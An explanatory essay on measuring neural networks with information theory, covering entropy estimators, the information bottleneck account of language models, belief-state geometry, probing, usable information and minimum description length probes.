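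When the network contains noise, the rescaling has a real effect. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing the next weight by 10 leaves the signal unchanged but reduces the noise that reaches the output to a tenth. The higher information then corresponds to a more reliable network. The 2020 review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* likewise emphasises that the noise must be intrinsic, with the network training on its own noisy activations. However, most networks in use have no such noise, and the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the size of the layer.

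**Soft entropy.** Conklin and colleagues wanted to measure language models, for which they found that ordinary binning takes too much memory. They use an estimator that Conklin introduced in 2025, which replaces bins with a set of random directions. It works as follows:

1. Take the activation vector of each token in a layer and divide it by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw n random directions w₁, …, wₙ. Conklin and colleagues use 100.
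3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the activation z and each direction. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Turn the cosines into probabilities with the formula pᵢ(z) = exp(cos(z, wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, wⱼ)/ε). The number ε is called the temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the closest direction.
5. Average these probabilities over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the result. Divide it by log n, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and average it over the layers.
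6. To find the mutual information with a label, such as which token the model received, repeat the calculation for each label separately. Then subtract the average of those entropies, weighted by how common each label is, from the overall entropy.

The temperature affects the estimate much as bin width does. Suppose two equally likely tokens have activations that point east and north, and the four reference directions are north, south, east and west. The exact activations identify the token, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. Before the division by log n, the estimator gives 1.00 bits at a temperature of 0.1 but only 0.47 bits at 0.5, because the higher temperature spreads a substantial share of each activation's probability to neighbouring directions. Conklin and colleagues adjust the temperature to the number of dimensions so that they can compare models of different sizes.

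The estimator measures how much someone would learn about the label from a reference direction drawn with these probabilities. With 100 directions, this can't exceed log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits per layer, however much information the exact activations contain.

The estimator uses only the directions of activations, so multiplying them all by 10 doesn't change the estimate. It also can't distinguish two activations that differ only in length. That is less of a problem in most transformers, which normalise the length of a vector before each block uses it. But rescaling a single neuron can still change the estimate. Suppose a ReLU layer maps two inputs to the activations (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. But the activations become (10, 0) and (10, 1),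 which are less than 6 degrees apart, so the two inputs are much harder to distinguish by direction.

**Matrix-based entropy.** This measure needs neither bins nor noise. A researcher puts the activation vectors into a matrix Z, with one row for each input or token, and calculates its singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on. Each singular value says how strongly the activations extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix-based entropy is

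S(Z) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².

If two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1, each pᵢ is one half, and the entropy is 1 bit. If one direction dominates, the entropy is close to zero.

Matrix-based entropy measures how many directions the activations use, rather than how many inputs someone could tell apart. It is therefore different from the entropy of the activations as a random variable. Suppose four equally likely inputs have the activations (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). They are all different, so the exact activations carry 2 bits about the input. But they lie on a single line, so the matrix-based entropy is zero.

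Rescaling the whole layer doesn't change the entropy, because every singular value is multiplied by the same factor. But the entropy does change if only one neuron is rescaled, even when the next layer's weights compensate so that the network computes the same function. For example, if the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (10, 0) and (0, 1), the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.08 bits.

| Measure | What it measures | What the researcher must choose | Effect of rescaling the whole layer | Effect of rescaling one neuron |
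|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mutual information | Which inputs have distinct activations | Nothing | None | None |
| Binned entropy | How evenly activations fill the bins | Bin width and position | Can change it | Can change it |
| Noise in the analysis only | How distinguishable activations are under that noise | Size and type of noise | Can change it | Can change it |
| Soft entropy | How widely directions are spread | Temperature and number of directions | None | Can change it |
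| Matrix-based entropy | How evenly activations extend over perpendicular directions | Nothing | None | Can change it |

The table applies when the bins and noise stay fixed and later weights compensate for the rescaling. Only the exact mutual information stays the same under both changes, but it is useless here because it is constant or infinite.

### Choosing a resolution

A measure that depends on resolution can still be informative. In the example with four activations, the entropies of 1, 1.5 and 2 bits are all correct, and together they describe how the activations are arranged. The step from 1.5 to 2 bits shows that two of them are very close together. Multiplying the activations by 10 gives the same entropies with bins ten times as wide. The network therefore has no single entropy, but the way its entropy changes with resolution reflects the geometry of its activations. A finding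 that holds over a wide range of resolutions is much more convincing than one that appears only with 30 bins.

Sometimes the task determines the resolution. If software classifies an input as a cat whenever the network's output exceeds 0.5, the output has two natural bins. Amjad and Geiger recommend choosing bins for the property a researcher cares about, such as whether a simple rule can separate the classes, rather than trying to approximate the true mutual information.

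For hidden layers, the relevant resolution depends on what later layers do. The activations 0.113 and 0.128 differ by only 0.015, but if the next weight is 1,000, the next neuron's input differs by 15. If the weight is 0.001, the difference probably doesn't matter. A researcher can't tell which case applies from the activations alone, and has to inspect the later weights or, more directly, change the activation slightly and see whether the output changes.

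The MNIST experiment with noisy networks comes close to such a test. Noise of 0.1 caused almost no extra errors, so a network can classify digits well without relying on differences between activations that are much smaller than the noise. But Goldfeld and colleagues trained those networks with the noise present. To find out whether an ordinary network relies on such small differences, they would have had to add the noise after training.

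## Explaining a whole language model by the information it keeps

The entropy of a hidden layer depends on the resolution of the measurement, but researchers can still compare networks by fixing the resolution and the inputs. Conklin and colleagues compared dozens of language models this way, using the soft entropy estimator. They argue that a language model is best understood as a lossy compression of its training data. Their work is probably the strongest case for explaining a large model with information measures.

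Lossy compression saves space by discarding detail that doesn't matter for some purpose. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay that accompanies the paper, Conklin gives the example of an MP3 file, which leaves out frequencies that people can't hear. For a language model, the purpose is to predict text, so the details worth keeping are those that help predict what comes next.

### The information plane

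In the information bottleneck theory, the best representation Z of an input X for predicting a target Y minimises the cost

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z).

The best representation carries no information if β is small, but as β becomes very large it includes everything that helps predict the target and nothing else.

Suppose X is the suit of a playing card, which has an entropy of 2 bits, and Y is its colour, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The table compares four possible representations for β = 2.

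| What Z records | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) − 2 I(Y;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| The colour | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| Whether the suit is one of hearts and spades | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The colour scores best. The third representation uses as many bits as the colour but doesn't help predict it, because hearts are red and spades are black.

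On the information plane, the horizontal axis is I(X;Z), which Conklin and colleagues call complexity, and the vertical axis is I(Y;Z), which they call expressivity. Each representation is a point, and a network traces a path as it trains. The bottleneck bound is the highest expressivity possible at each level of complexity. For the cards, the bound rises diagonally to 1 bit on each axis, then stays flat because there is only 1 bit to learn about the colour.

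The two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported would appear on the plane as a rise, then a move left towards the bound. Conklin and colleagues looked for this disputed path in language models.

### Language models in training

They mainly studied OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They ran each checkpoint on 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text, and measured the activations in every layer.

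A language model's input is all the text so far, but most long passages occur only once, so a researcher can't measure how activations vary for a given passage. Conklin and colleagues therefore used only the most recent tokens as X and the same number of following tokens as Y, with a width of one to four tokens for each. For example, when the model reaches "the" in "touched the keys", a width of one makes X "the" and Y "keys". To estimate I(X;Z), they grouped the activations by X, so at a width of two they grouped them by the last two tokens.

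The OLMo2 model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) followed the predicted path. Complexity and expressivity rose together early in training. Then, about when the model's prediction error began to level off, complexity fell while expressivity stayed roughly the same. Bhatia (2026) reports in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* that Conklin compared the path's shape to a "7".

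With widths of three and four, complexity and expressivity both fell in the later phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the text before a given point and the text after it are so alike. Unlike an image and its label, two stretches of English are statistically similar, so a model can hardly compress one without also compressing the other.

The 32B model followed a path similar to the 7B model's. The 1B model gained information as expected, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. Conklin and colleagues think it may have been too small to compress so much data.

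But size alone can't explain the difference. In the older Pythia family, the 1.4B model compressed, while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the 1B OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues conclude that the larger Pythia model was undertrained, and that a model's ability to compress may depend on its size relative to the amount of training data. This explanation would fit all these results, but they proposed it after seeing the results and had checkpoints from only eight models.

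The two phases in the 7B model are fairly robust. They also appeared with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and on two other datasets. The estimate also depends on the estimator's temperature, which none of these checks varied independently.

### A simplified bound

Conklin and colleagues also plotted 75 finished models and found that they clustered near the bound. This bound was not the true bottleneck bound, which they could compute only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. They used the diagonal line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z) instead, and defined a model's optimality as

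I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z),

which is 1 on the diagonal. They acknowledge that the true bound is generally lower.

The gap can be large when the target is hard to predict. Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 11% of the time, so X carries 0.5 bits about Y. A representation that is an exact copy of X carries 1 bit about X and 0.5 bits about Y, so its optimality is 0.5. Yet discarding any of that information would make predictions of Y worse. Text is hard to predict too, so an optimality below 1 doesn't show that a model keeps useless information. This matters less when researchers compare models on the same text, although models with different vocabularies divide that text into different tokens.

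Using only the last few tokens as X is also a problem, because the data processing inequality makes the diagonal a limit only if X includes everything in the input that Z depends on. For example, suppose the first two bits of a sequence are random and each later bit copies the one two places before it, as in 0, 1, 0, 1. If X is only the current bit, an activation that stores only the previous bit carries no information about X but 1 bit about the next bit, so it lies above the diagonal. Some of Conklin and colleagues' estimates with a width of four did cross the diagonal. They attribute this to sparse data, but a model that uses earlier text well could also cross it even if the estimates were accurate.

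Optimality is therefore better understood as a ratio than as a distance from perfect compression. The ratio is the information about upcoming tokens divided by the information about recent ones. It could still be useful if it predicted how well models perform.

### Does compression predict performance?

Conklin and colleagues compared their measures with the average scores of 47 models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They used rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The first three measures in the table use a width of one token.

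| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 (not statistically significant) |
| Optimality, I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the mutual information between a model's activations and a label for whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. Conklin and colleagues calculated it from 10,000 samples of a separate dataset called Tulu.

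These are substantial correlations for measures that don't use the benchmark questions. The square of a rank correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is 27% for optimality and 58% for preference information. Optimality did not predict scores on the instruction-following benchmark (0.07), but preference information did (0.39).

The result for preference information is less surprising given that the preferred responses in Tulu are often more relevant or more correct, as Conklin and colleagues point out. A model with high preference information therefore has activations that distinguish good answers from bad ones, and most benchmarks test something similar.

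Model size could also explain part of the pattern, because larger models tend to score higher and, in the OLMo2 family, compress better. Conklin and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of parameter count, but the figures in the table don't include this correction. Even a partial correlation wouldn't rule out other common causes, such as better training data. The 47 models also come from only six families, and models in the same family often share data and methods, so they provide less evidence than 47 unrelated models would.

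In a podcast interview that Bhatia summarises, Conklin and his co-author Tom Hosking say that behaviour is a poor guide to what a model has learned. For example, a model can get a high score because the test questions were in its training data. A measure that never uses those questions might expose the problem. But the main evidence for optimality is its correlation with benchmark scores, and that correlation can't show that optimality detects anything the benchmarks miss. A better test would compare how well models with the same scores but different optimality do on new tasks.

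Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, had already tried something closer to this test, using networks they had deliberately given weaknesses. They measured the binned entropy of each neuron and the mutual information between pairs of neurons. In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that 0 to 4 were usually green and 5 to 9 usually red, then trained networks to tell the two groups apart. The more reliably colour predicted the group in training, the more the networks relied on it and the worse they did on images without this pattern. The neurons in networks that relied more on colour also had lower entropy and shared more information with one another.

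Bansal and colleagues found the opposite in networks that had memorised individual examples, such as a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks had high entropy, and their neurons shared little information. Low and high entropy can therefore be signs of different kinds of failure. The results were less clear on a more natural task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies. The network trained on the original, gender-biased data had the lowest entropy, but entropy did not consistently rank the networks trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce the bias.

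The coloured digits also expose a gap in the argument that compression leads to generalisation. If the colours are completely reliable in training, a representation that records only the colour carries roughly 1 bit of information about the image and 1 bit about the label. So does a representation that records only which group the digit's shape belongs to. Both are at the same point on the information plane, and both are optimal. But if someone swaps the colours, predictions based on colour are always wrong, while predictions based on shape are still right.

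In his essay, Conklin argues that language models generalise so well because compression places inputs with similar roles close together. He also recognises that a compression scheme suits a particular source. An MP3 of a dog whistle, for instance, would probably lose the only sound in the recording. The coloured digits show that a network's compression can likewise be optimal for its training data but bad for other data.

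### The argument from whole systems

Conklin and colleagues do not regard their measures as a stopgap until someone works out a model's circuits. They cite "More Is Different", a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson, in support of studying the model as a whole. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Large distributed systems are hard to understand through their parts alone.
2. A language model is a large distributed system.
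3. So a language model is hard to understand through its parts alone.
4. The compression account describes the whole model and helps to predict how well it performs.
5. So a language model is best understood as a lossy compression.

The first three steps are plausible. Anderson accepted that everything in nature obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that we could simply work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. He thought scientists need new concepts at each level of size and complexity.

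This shows that knowing the parts isn't enough, but knowing them may still be necessary. Superconductivity, one of Anderson's examples, is a property of a whole piece of metal, not of any single electron. Yet physicists explain it by describing how the electrons form pairs and how the pairs behave collectively. Their theory combines concepts that apply only to the whole with an account of what the parts do.

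Mechanistic researchers can therefore accept step 3. A mechanistic account covers how the parts are organised as well as the parts, and the two adding networks differed only in how their neurons were connected. To reach step 5, Conklin and colleagues would need to show that the compression account is better than an account of the parts and their organisation. Step 4 doesn't show this because it doesn't compare the two accounts.

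Some systems can be explained without their parts, at least for some questions. Someone who knows the pressure of a gas can predict that it will double if they halve the volume at a constant temperature, without tracking its molecules. This explanation passes Woodward's test because it predicts what would happen if things were different. A theory of whole language models could pass in the same way if it predicted how performance would change when someone changed the model's complexity or expressivity.

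Conklin and colleagues compared existing models. They did not change one model's optimality to see whether its performance improved, so they have not established a law of this kind. The experiment should be possible because their estimator is differentiable, so training could reward or penalise compression directly. They suggest using optimality to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but leave testing these ideas to future work.

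The results answer the question of how well a network will perform better than they answer the other three, though only roughly. They are also relevant to why training produces the representations it does. The larger OLMo2 models follow the path that the bottleneck theory predicts for a network learning to predict text, but this doesn't show that compression caused their predictions to improve.

The results explain little about how a model computes. A table in Conklin's essay lists what different kinds of compression discard. MP3 discards frequencies outside human hearing, JPEG discards subtle variations in colour, and the entry for language models is a question mark. The paper provides part of the answer. Most of the information in the OLMo2 models concerns the last four tokens, and in better models a smaller share concerns the current token and a larger share concerns the ones just before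 it. But these measurements don't show which components combine those tokens, or what they compute from them.

### Predicting the shape of a representation

Computational mechanics, a theory of information that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since the late 1980s, can make more detailed predictions than these. It specifies which distinctions an optimal predictor has to make, as well as how many bits they require. The predictor needs different representations for two pasts if they lead to different probabilities for the future, and can otherwise treat them as the same.

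Suppose a machine has a hidden switch with three positions, A, B and C. At each step, the machine prints the letter of the current position with probability 0.8, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.1. The switch then stays where it is with probability 0.9, or moves to each of the other two positions with probability 0.05. An observer who sees only the letters can't be sure where the switch is, but can calculate a probability for each position. In computational mechanics, this set of probabilities is called a belief state.

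At first, each position has a probability of one third. If the machine prints A, the probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Because the switch may then move, each probability p changes to 0.05 + 0.85p, giving 0.730, 0.135 and 0.135.

Now suppose the next letter is B. The observer multiplies each probability by the chance that the switch would print B from that position, which gives 0.073, 0.108 and 0.0135. The observer then divides each result by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and allows for another possible move, which gives 0.369, 0.522 and 0.109.

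| Letters so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.730 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| AA | 0.862 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| AB | 0.369 | 0.522 | 0.109 |
| BA | 0.522 | 0.369 | 0.109 |

AB and BA contain the same letters but lead to different belief states, so an optimal predictor must distinguish them. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B or C. The theory therefore gives every sequence of letters an exact position in the triangle, and researchers can check whether a network's activations have the same arrangement.

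Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained a small transformer only to predict the next token in sequences from a process much like the switch, with three hidden states and three tokens. The transformer never received the hidden states. The belief states of this process form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. When they fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the triangle, the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A linear map has too few adjustable numbers to create such a detailed pattern by itself.

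Shai and colleagues also studied a process that repeatedly generates two random bits followed by their XOR. Some belief states imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. A network's last layer doesn't need to distinguish these states, because its output concerns only the next token. The researchers recovered the full set of belief states by combining activations from several layers.

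This is much stronger evidence for an information-based theory than a correlation of 0.52, because the researchers used the theory to predict a complicated pattern in advance and then found it. But they could calculate that pattern only because they had designed the processes themselves. Nobody has a list of the hidden states that generate English, so there is no comparable prediction for a large language model as a whole.

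Even for the switch, the belief states don't show how a network computes them. The observer in the example reads one letter at a time and computes each belief state from the previous one. An attention head takes a weighted average over all the earlier tokens at once, so a single layer of attention can't follow the same procedure.

Mateusz Piotrowski, Paul Riechers and colleagues investigated what transformers do instead in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). They concluded that the first attention layer performs a restricted, parallel version of the belief update, and that later layers refine the result. They adapted the equations for optimal prediction to the limits of attention, and used them to predict the head's attention pattern and the vectors it moves between positions. Their account is mechanistic, but they found it using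 a theory of optimal prediction.

The switch shows why the result needs refining. On its own, an A raises the probability of A by 0.397 and lowers the other two by 0.198 each, and these changes are multiplied by 0.85 with every further step. If a head added up the separate effects of the two letters in AB, it would get 0.47, 0.56 and −0.03 for A, B and C, but a probability can't be negative. The correct values are 0.369, 0.522 and 0.109.

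## Networks with equal information and different computations

The theory of belief states specifies what an optimal predictor has to distinguish, but not how a network computes those distinctions. Entropy also doesn't show how the two adding networks differed, since their hidden neurons had equal entropy but added different digits. Mutual information would have distinguished the networks, because a + b carries information about a and b + c does not. A harder test for information measures needs two networks that also match on mutual information.

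### Two ways to compute XOR

A threshold neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden neurons of this kind can compute Y = A XOR B in more than one way.

Network 1 has one hidden neuron for A OR B, which is active when A + B exceeds 0.5, and one for A AND B, which is active when A + B exceeds 1.5. Its output neuron subtracts AND from OR. Network 2 has one hidden neuron for A AND NOT B, which is active when A − B exceeds 0.5, and one for B AND NOT A, which is active when B − A exceeds 0.5. Its output neuron adds the two.

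| A | B | OR, AND | Network 1 output | A AND NOT B, B AND NOT A | Network 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Let A and B be independent fair bits. Each of the four hidden neurons takes one value on three of the four input combinations and the other value on the remaining one, so each has an entropy of 0.811 bits. In both networks, the pair of hidden neurons produces three patterns, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so its joint entropy is 1.5 bits.

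The information about Y also matches. Each of the four neurons gives 0.311 bits about Y and the same amount about A, by the calculation that gave 0.31 bits for the AND neuron and A. Each pair determines Y on every input, but it determines A on only half of the inputs and gives no information about A on the other half.

| Quantity | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each hidden neuron | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
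| Entropy of the pair | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Information from each neuron about Y | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Information from each neuron about A | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Information from the pair about Y | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information from the pair about A | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

The hidden layers of A and B are at the same point on the information plane, each with 1.5 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the target.

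Interventions reveal differences between the networks that nobody could predict from the table of information values. Removing the AND neuron from Network 1 changes its output to A OR B, which is wrong only for the input 11. Removing the B AND NOT A neuron from Network 2 makes its output wrong only for 01. Removing the other hidden neuron instead makes Network 1 wrong on three inputs and Network 2 wrong on one.

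### A variable that does separate them

A defender of information measures can reasonably reply that the table should also have included A AND B. Network 1's hidden layer gives all 0.811 bits of information about A AND B, because one of its neurons computes it. Network 2's hidden layer gives only 0.311 bits, because it has the same activations for 00 and 11.

The obvious reason to measure information about A AND B is that the researcher suspects one of the networks computes it. In that case, the researcher already has a hypothesis about the mechanism, and the measurement only checks it.

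With two input bits, a researcher could avoid this by trying every yes-or-no function of A and B. There are seven, leaving out constants and negations. Three of them, A, B and A XOR B, give the same values for both networks. The other four, A OR B, A AND B, A AND NOT B, and B AND NOT A, separate the networks, and these are the functions that the four hidden neurons compute. So a blind search would find the right variables here. But with the twelve input bits of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiments, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ yes-or-no functions, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Anyone studying a larger network therefore needs some reason to choose one variable over another.

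In practice, the reason for choosing particular labels often comes from outside the network. Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, trained small transformers to translate sentences into formal expressions, and measured how much information each dimension of the activations shared with three sets of labels: words, parts of speech, and pairs of neighbouring words. Late in training, information about word pairs rose and information about single words fell. The labels came from linguistics, and choosing them amounts to a guess about what the model represents, but not about how it computes. Conklin and Smith contrast their approach with attempts to infer "source code" from weights.

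Choosing a variable therefore supplies only part of a mechanistic hypothesis. It specifies a quantity that the network might compute, but not which component computes it or what later components do with it. Those missing parts matter even in the XOR example. Suppose a single neuron adds A and B, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. This neuron also carries 0.811 bits of information about A AND B, although nothing in it computes A AND B. It carries exactly as much information as Network 1's hidden layer about every possible variable.

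### Recoding and encryption

The sum carries the same information as Network 1's hidden layer because each can be worked out from the other. The patterns (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) correspond to the sums 0, 1 and 2. An invertible recoding of a layer's activations, such as this one, leaves their mutual information with every other variable unchanged.

Encryption is an extreme case. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider text encrypted with RSA, a widely used scheme, when the public key is known. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the encrypted copy has the same mutual information as the plain one with anything a researcher might want to predict. Yet a person or a language model could make use of only the plain copy. (The key has to stay fixed. If B is a fresh random key for each message A,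 then A XOR B carries no information about A at all.)

This complicates probing, a common method in which researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, they might train a probe to predict whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. If the probe succeeds, they may conclude that the network represents parts of speech.

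Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, asked what such a probe could show about BERT, a transformer that represents each word in the context of its whole sentence. They assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations. Let S be the sentence and T a grammatical label. Then

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;S).

The left-hand inequality holds because BERT computes its activations from the sentence, and the right-hand one holds because the sentence can be recovered from the activations. So the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and researchers using a perfect probe would learn about English but nothing about BERT. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that neuroscientists call a version of this problem "decoding from the retina". An unrestricted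 decoder could find objects in the retina's signals, but this doesn't show that the retina recognises objects.

Pimentel and colleagues also trained the best probes they could in eleven languages, and compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT can't have less information about parts of speech than fastText, since its activations determine the word. But in six of the languages, the estimate for BERT was slightly lower. In Basque, for instance, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. The researchers attribute this to training the probes on limited data. Their estimates therefore depended partly on how easy the information was to extract, and they recommended that future work define ease of extraction properly.

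*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the assumption that activations are unique to each prompt for the type of transformer behind most chatbots, in which each position depends only on the text up to that point. The proof starts from the squared distance between the final activations for two different prompts. This is a very smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof gives weights for which it isn't zero, so a network with randomly chosen starting weights has probability zero of giving the two prompts the same activation. The paper also shows that gradient descent preserves this property.

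The proof treats activations as real numbers, but computers round them. Even with rounding, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same activation in any model they tested. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Their method needs the activations at every position. It finds the tokens in order, trying candidates at each position until one reproduces the activation there. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem in which a model's output probabilities would also identify the prompt.

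This theorem concerns exact activations, so it is compatible with Conklin and colleagues' description of language models as lossy compressions, which is based on activations measured at a limited resolution. The theorem applies before training as well as after, so the activations of a language model with random weights contain exactly as much information about the grammar of its prompt as those of a fully trained one. This is the theorem's most damaging consequence for exact mutual information as a way to explain computation.

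### Usable information

Xu and colleagues repair the problem by restricting who does the decoding. They choose a class of decoders, V, and let f[x](y) be the probability that a decoder f gives to the value y after seeing x. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise that any decoder in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing X:

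I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the best that the class can do without seeing X. A decoder must be free to ignore X, so the result is never negative. If the class includes every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. The arrow is there because the measure isn't symmetric. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than finding them from their product.

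For the XOR networks, let V contain only linear decoders, which compute a weighted sum and turn it into a probability. Such a decoder can't predict A XOR B from A and B themselves. Its best output is a probability of one half every time, so the usable information is 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. But a weighted sum of either network's hidden layer gives A XOR B directly, so the usable information there is 1 bit.

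Computation can increase usable information, but it can't increase mutual information, because of the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message, for example, increases its usable information. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it describes what a network's layers are good for. Usable information also distinguishes Network 1's hidden layer from the neuron that adds A and B. A linear decoder's output can only rise or fall as the sum grows, so it can't single out the middle value, and the decoder gets 0 bits about Y from the sum. Rescaling a neuron can change its binned entropy even when the computation stays the same, but it doesn't change the usable information if the decoder's weights are unrestricted.

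But usable information doesn't distinguish Network 1 from Network 2. Each hidden layer has three patterns that don't lie on a straight line, so a linear decoder can extract all the information that the layer contains about any yes-or-no variable. Every figure in the earlier comparison therefore stays the same. Measuring usable information solves the problem of encrypted information, but a researcher would still have to think of A AND B as a variable to test.

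### Description length

Usable information depends on a sharp limit, since a decoder is either in the class or not. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead allow a complicated probe but charge for it. They imagine that Alice knows a set of activations and the correct label for each, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to shorten the message, but Bob needs the probe too, so the total cost is

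description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" describes two ways to calculate how many bits Alice needs to send Bob a dataset's labels when both already have the network's activations. In the variational code, Alice also sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that don't have to be precise. In the online code, she sends only labels. She sends a small first block without a probe, and then she and Bob each train the same probe on that block. They use it to encode and decode the next block, retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The online code is shorter when the probe can learn from few examples.

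Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. They used John Hewitt and Percy Liang's control task, which assigns each word a random part of speech, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. The figures below are for ELMo's lowest layer, which gives each word a fixed vector.

| Measure | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an ordinary probe | 93.7% | 96.3% |
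| Variational code | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| Online code | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |

Judged by accuracy, the layer represents the random labels better than the real ones. This is possible because the word alone determines its random label, whereas its real part of speech also depends on the context. But the probe for the random labels was far more complicated. After the method removed unnecessary neurons, its two hidden layers had 214 and 137 neurons, compared with 33 and 49 for the real labels. Across ten probe designs, the random labels had higher accuracy than the real ones in eight, but a shorter description length in none.

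Description length also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. When the researchers replaced the weights above ELMo's lowest layer with random ones and used a larger dataset, part-of-speech accuracy at the next layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. But the code for the lowest layer was even longer, at 462 kilobits. The random layers had made parts of speech much easier to extract by mixing in the surrounding words. A short code is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to compute a property.

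The measure also depends on the amount of data. Describing a probe takes a roughly fixed number of bits, so with a million times as many labels those bits would hardly matter, and the average number of bits per label would approach the ordinary conditional entropy. The measure depends on the type of probe too. If the activations were encrypted, Alice could in principle send Bob a short decryption program and key, and he could then read the labels off the activations with few additional bits. Voita and Titov's codes would be long in this case only because their probes are ordinary neural networks, which would be very unlikely to learn the key in training.

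*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines *epiplexity* as the structure in data that an observer with limited computing power could learn. The definition excludes content that only looks random to such an observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. So far, epiplexity is mainly a tool for choosing training data rather than for examining a network's layers.

### Matching the probe to the next layer

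If the result depends on the class of decoders, a researcher needs a reason to choose one class over another. The natural choice is the network itself, because its later layers are the only decoders that affect its output. A linear probe suits the last layer of a language model, which computes weighted sums and turns them into probabilities, but it suits other layers less well.

A linear decoder gets 0 bits about Y from the neuron that adds A and B, but the rest of the network may still be able to use the information that neuron carries about Y. If the next layer consists of threshold neurons, one can test whether the sum exceeds 0.5 and another whether it exceeds 1.5. These two neurons reproduce Network 1's hidden layer, from which the output neuron can compute XOR.

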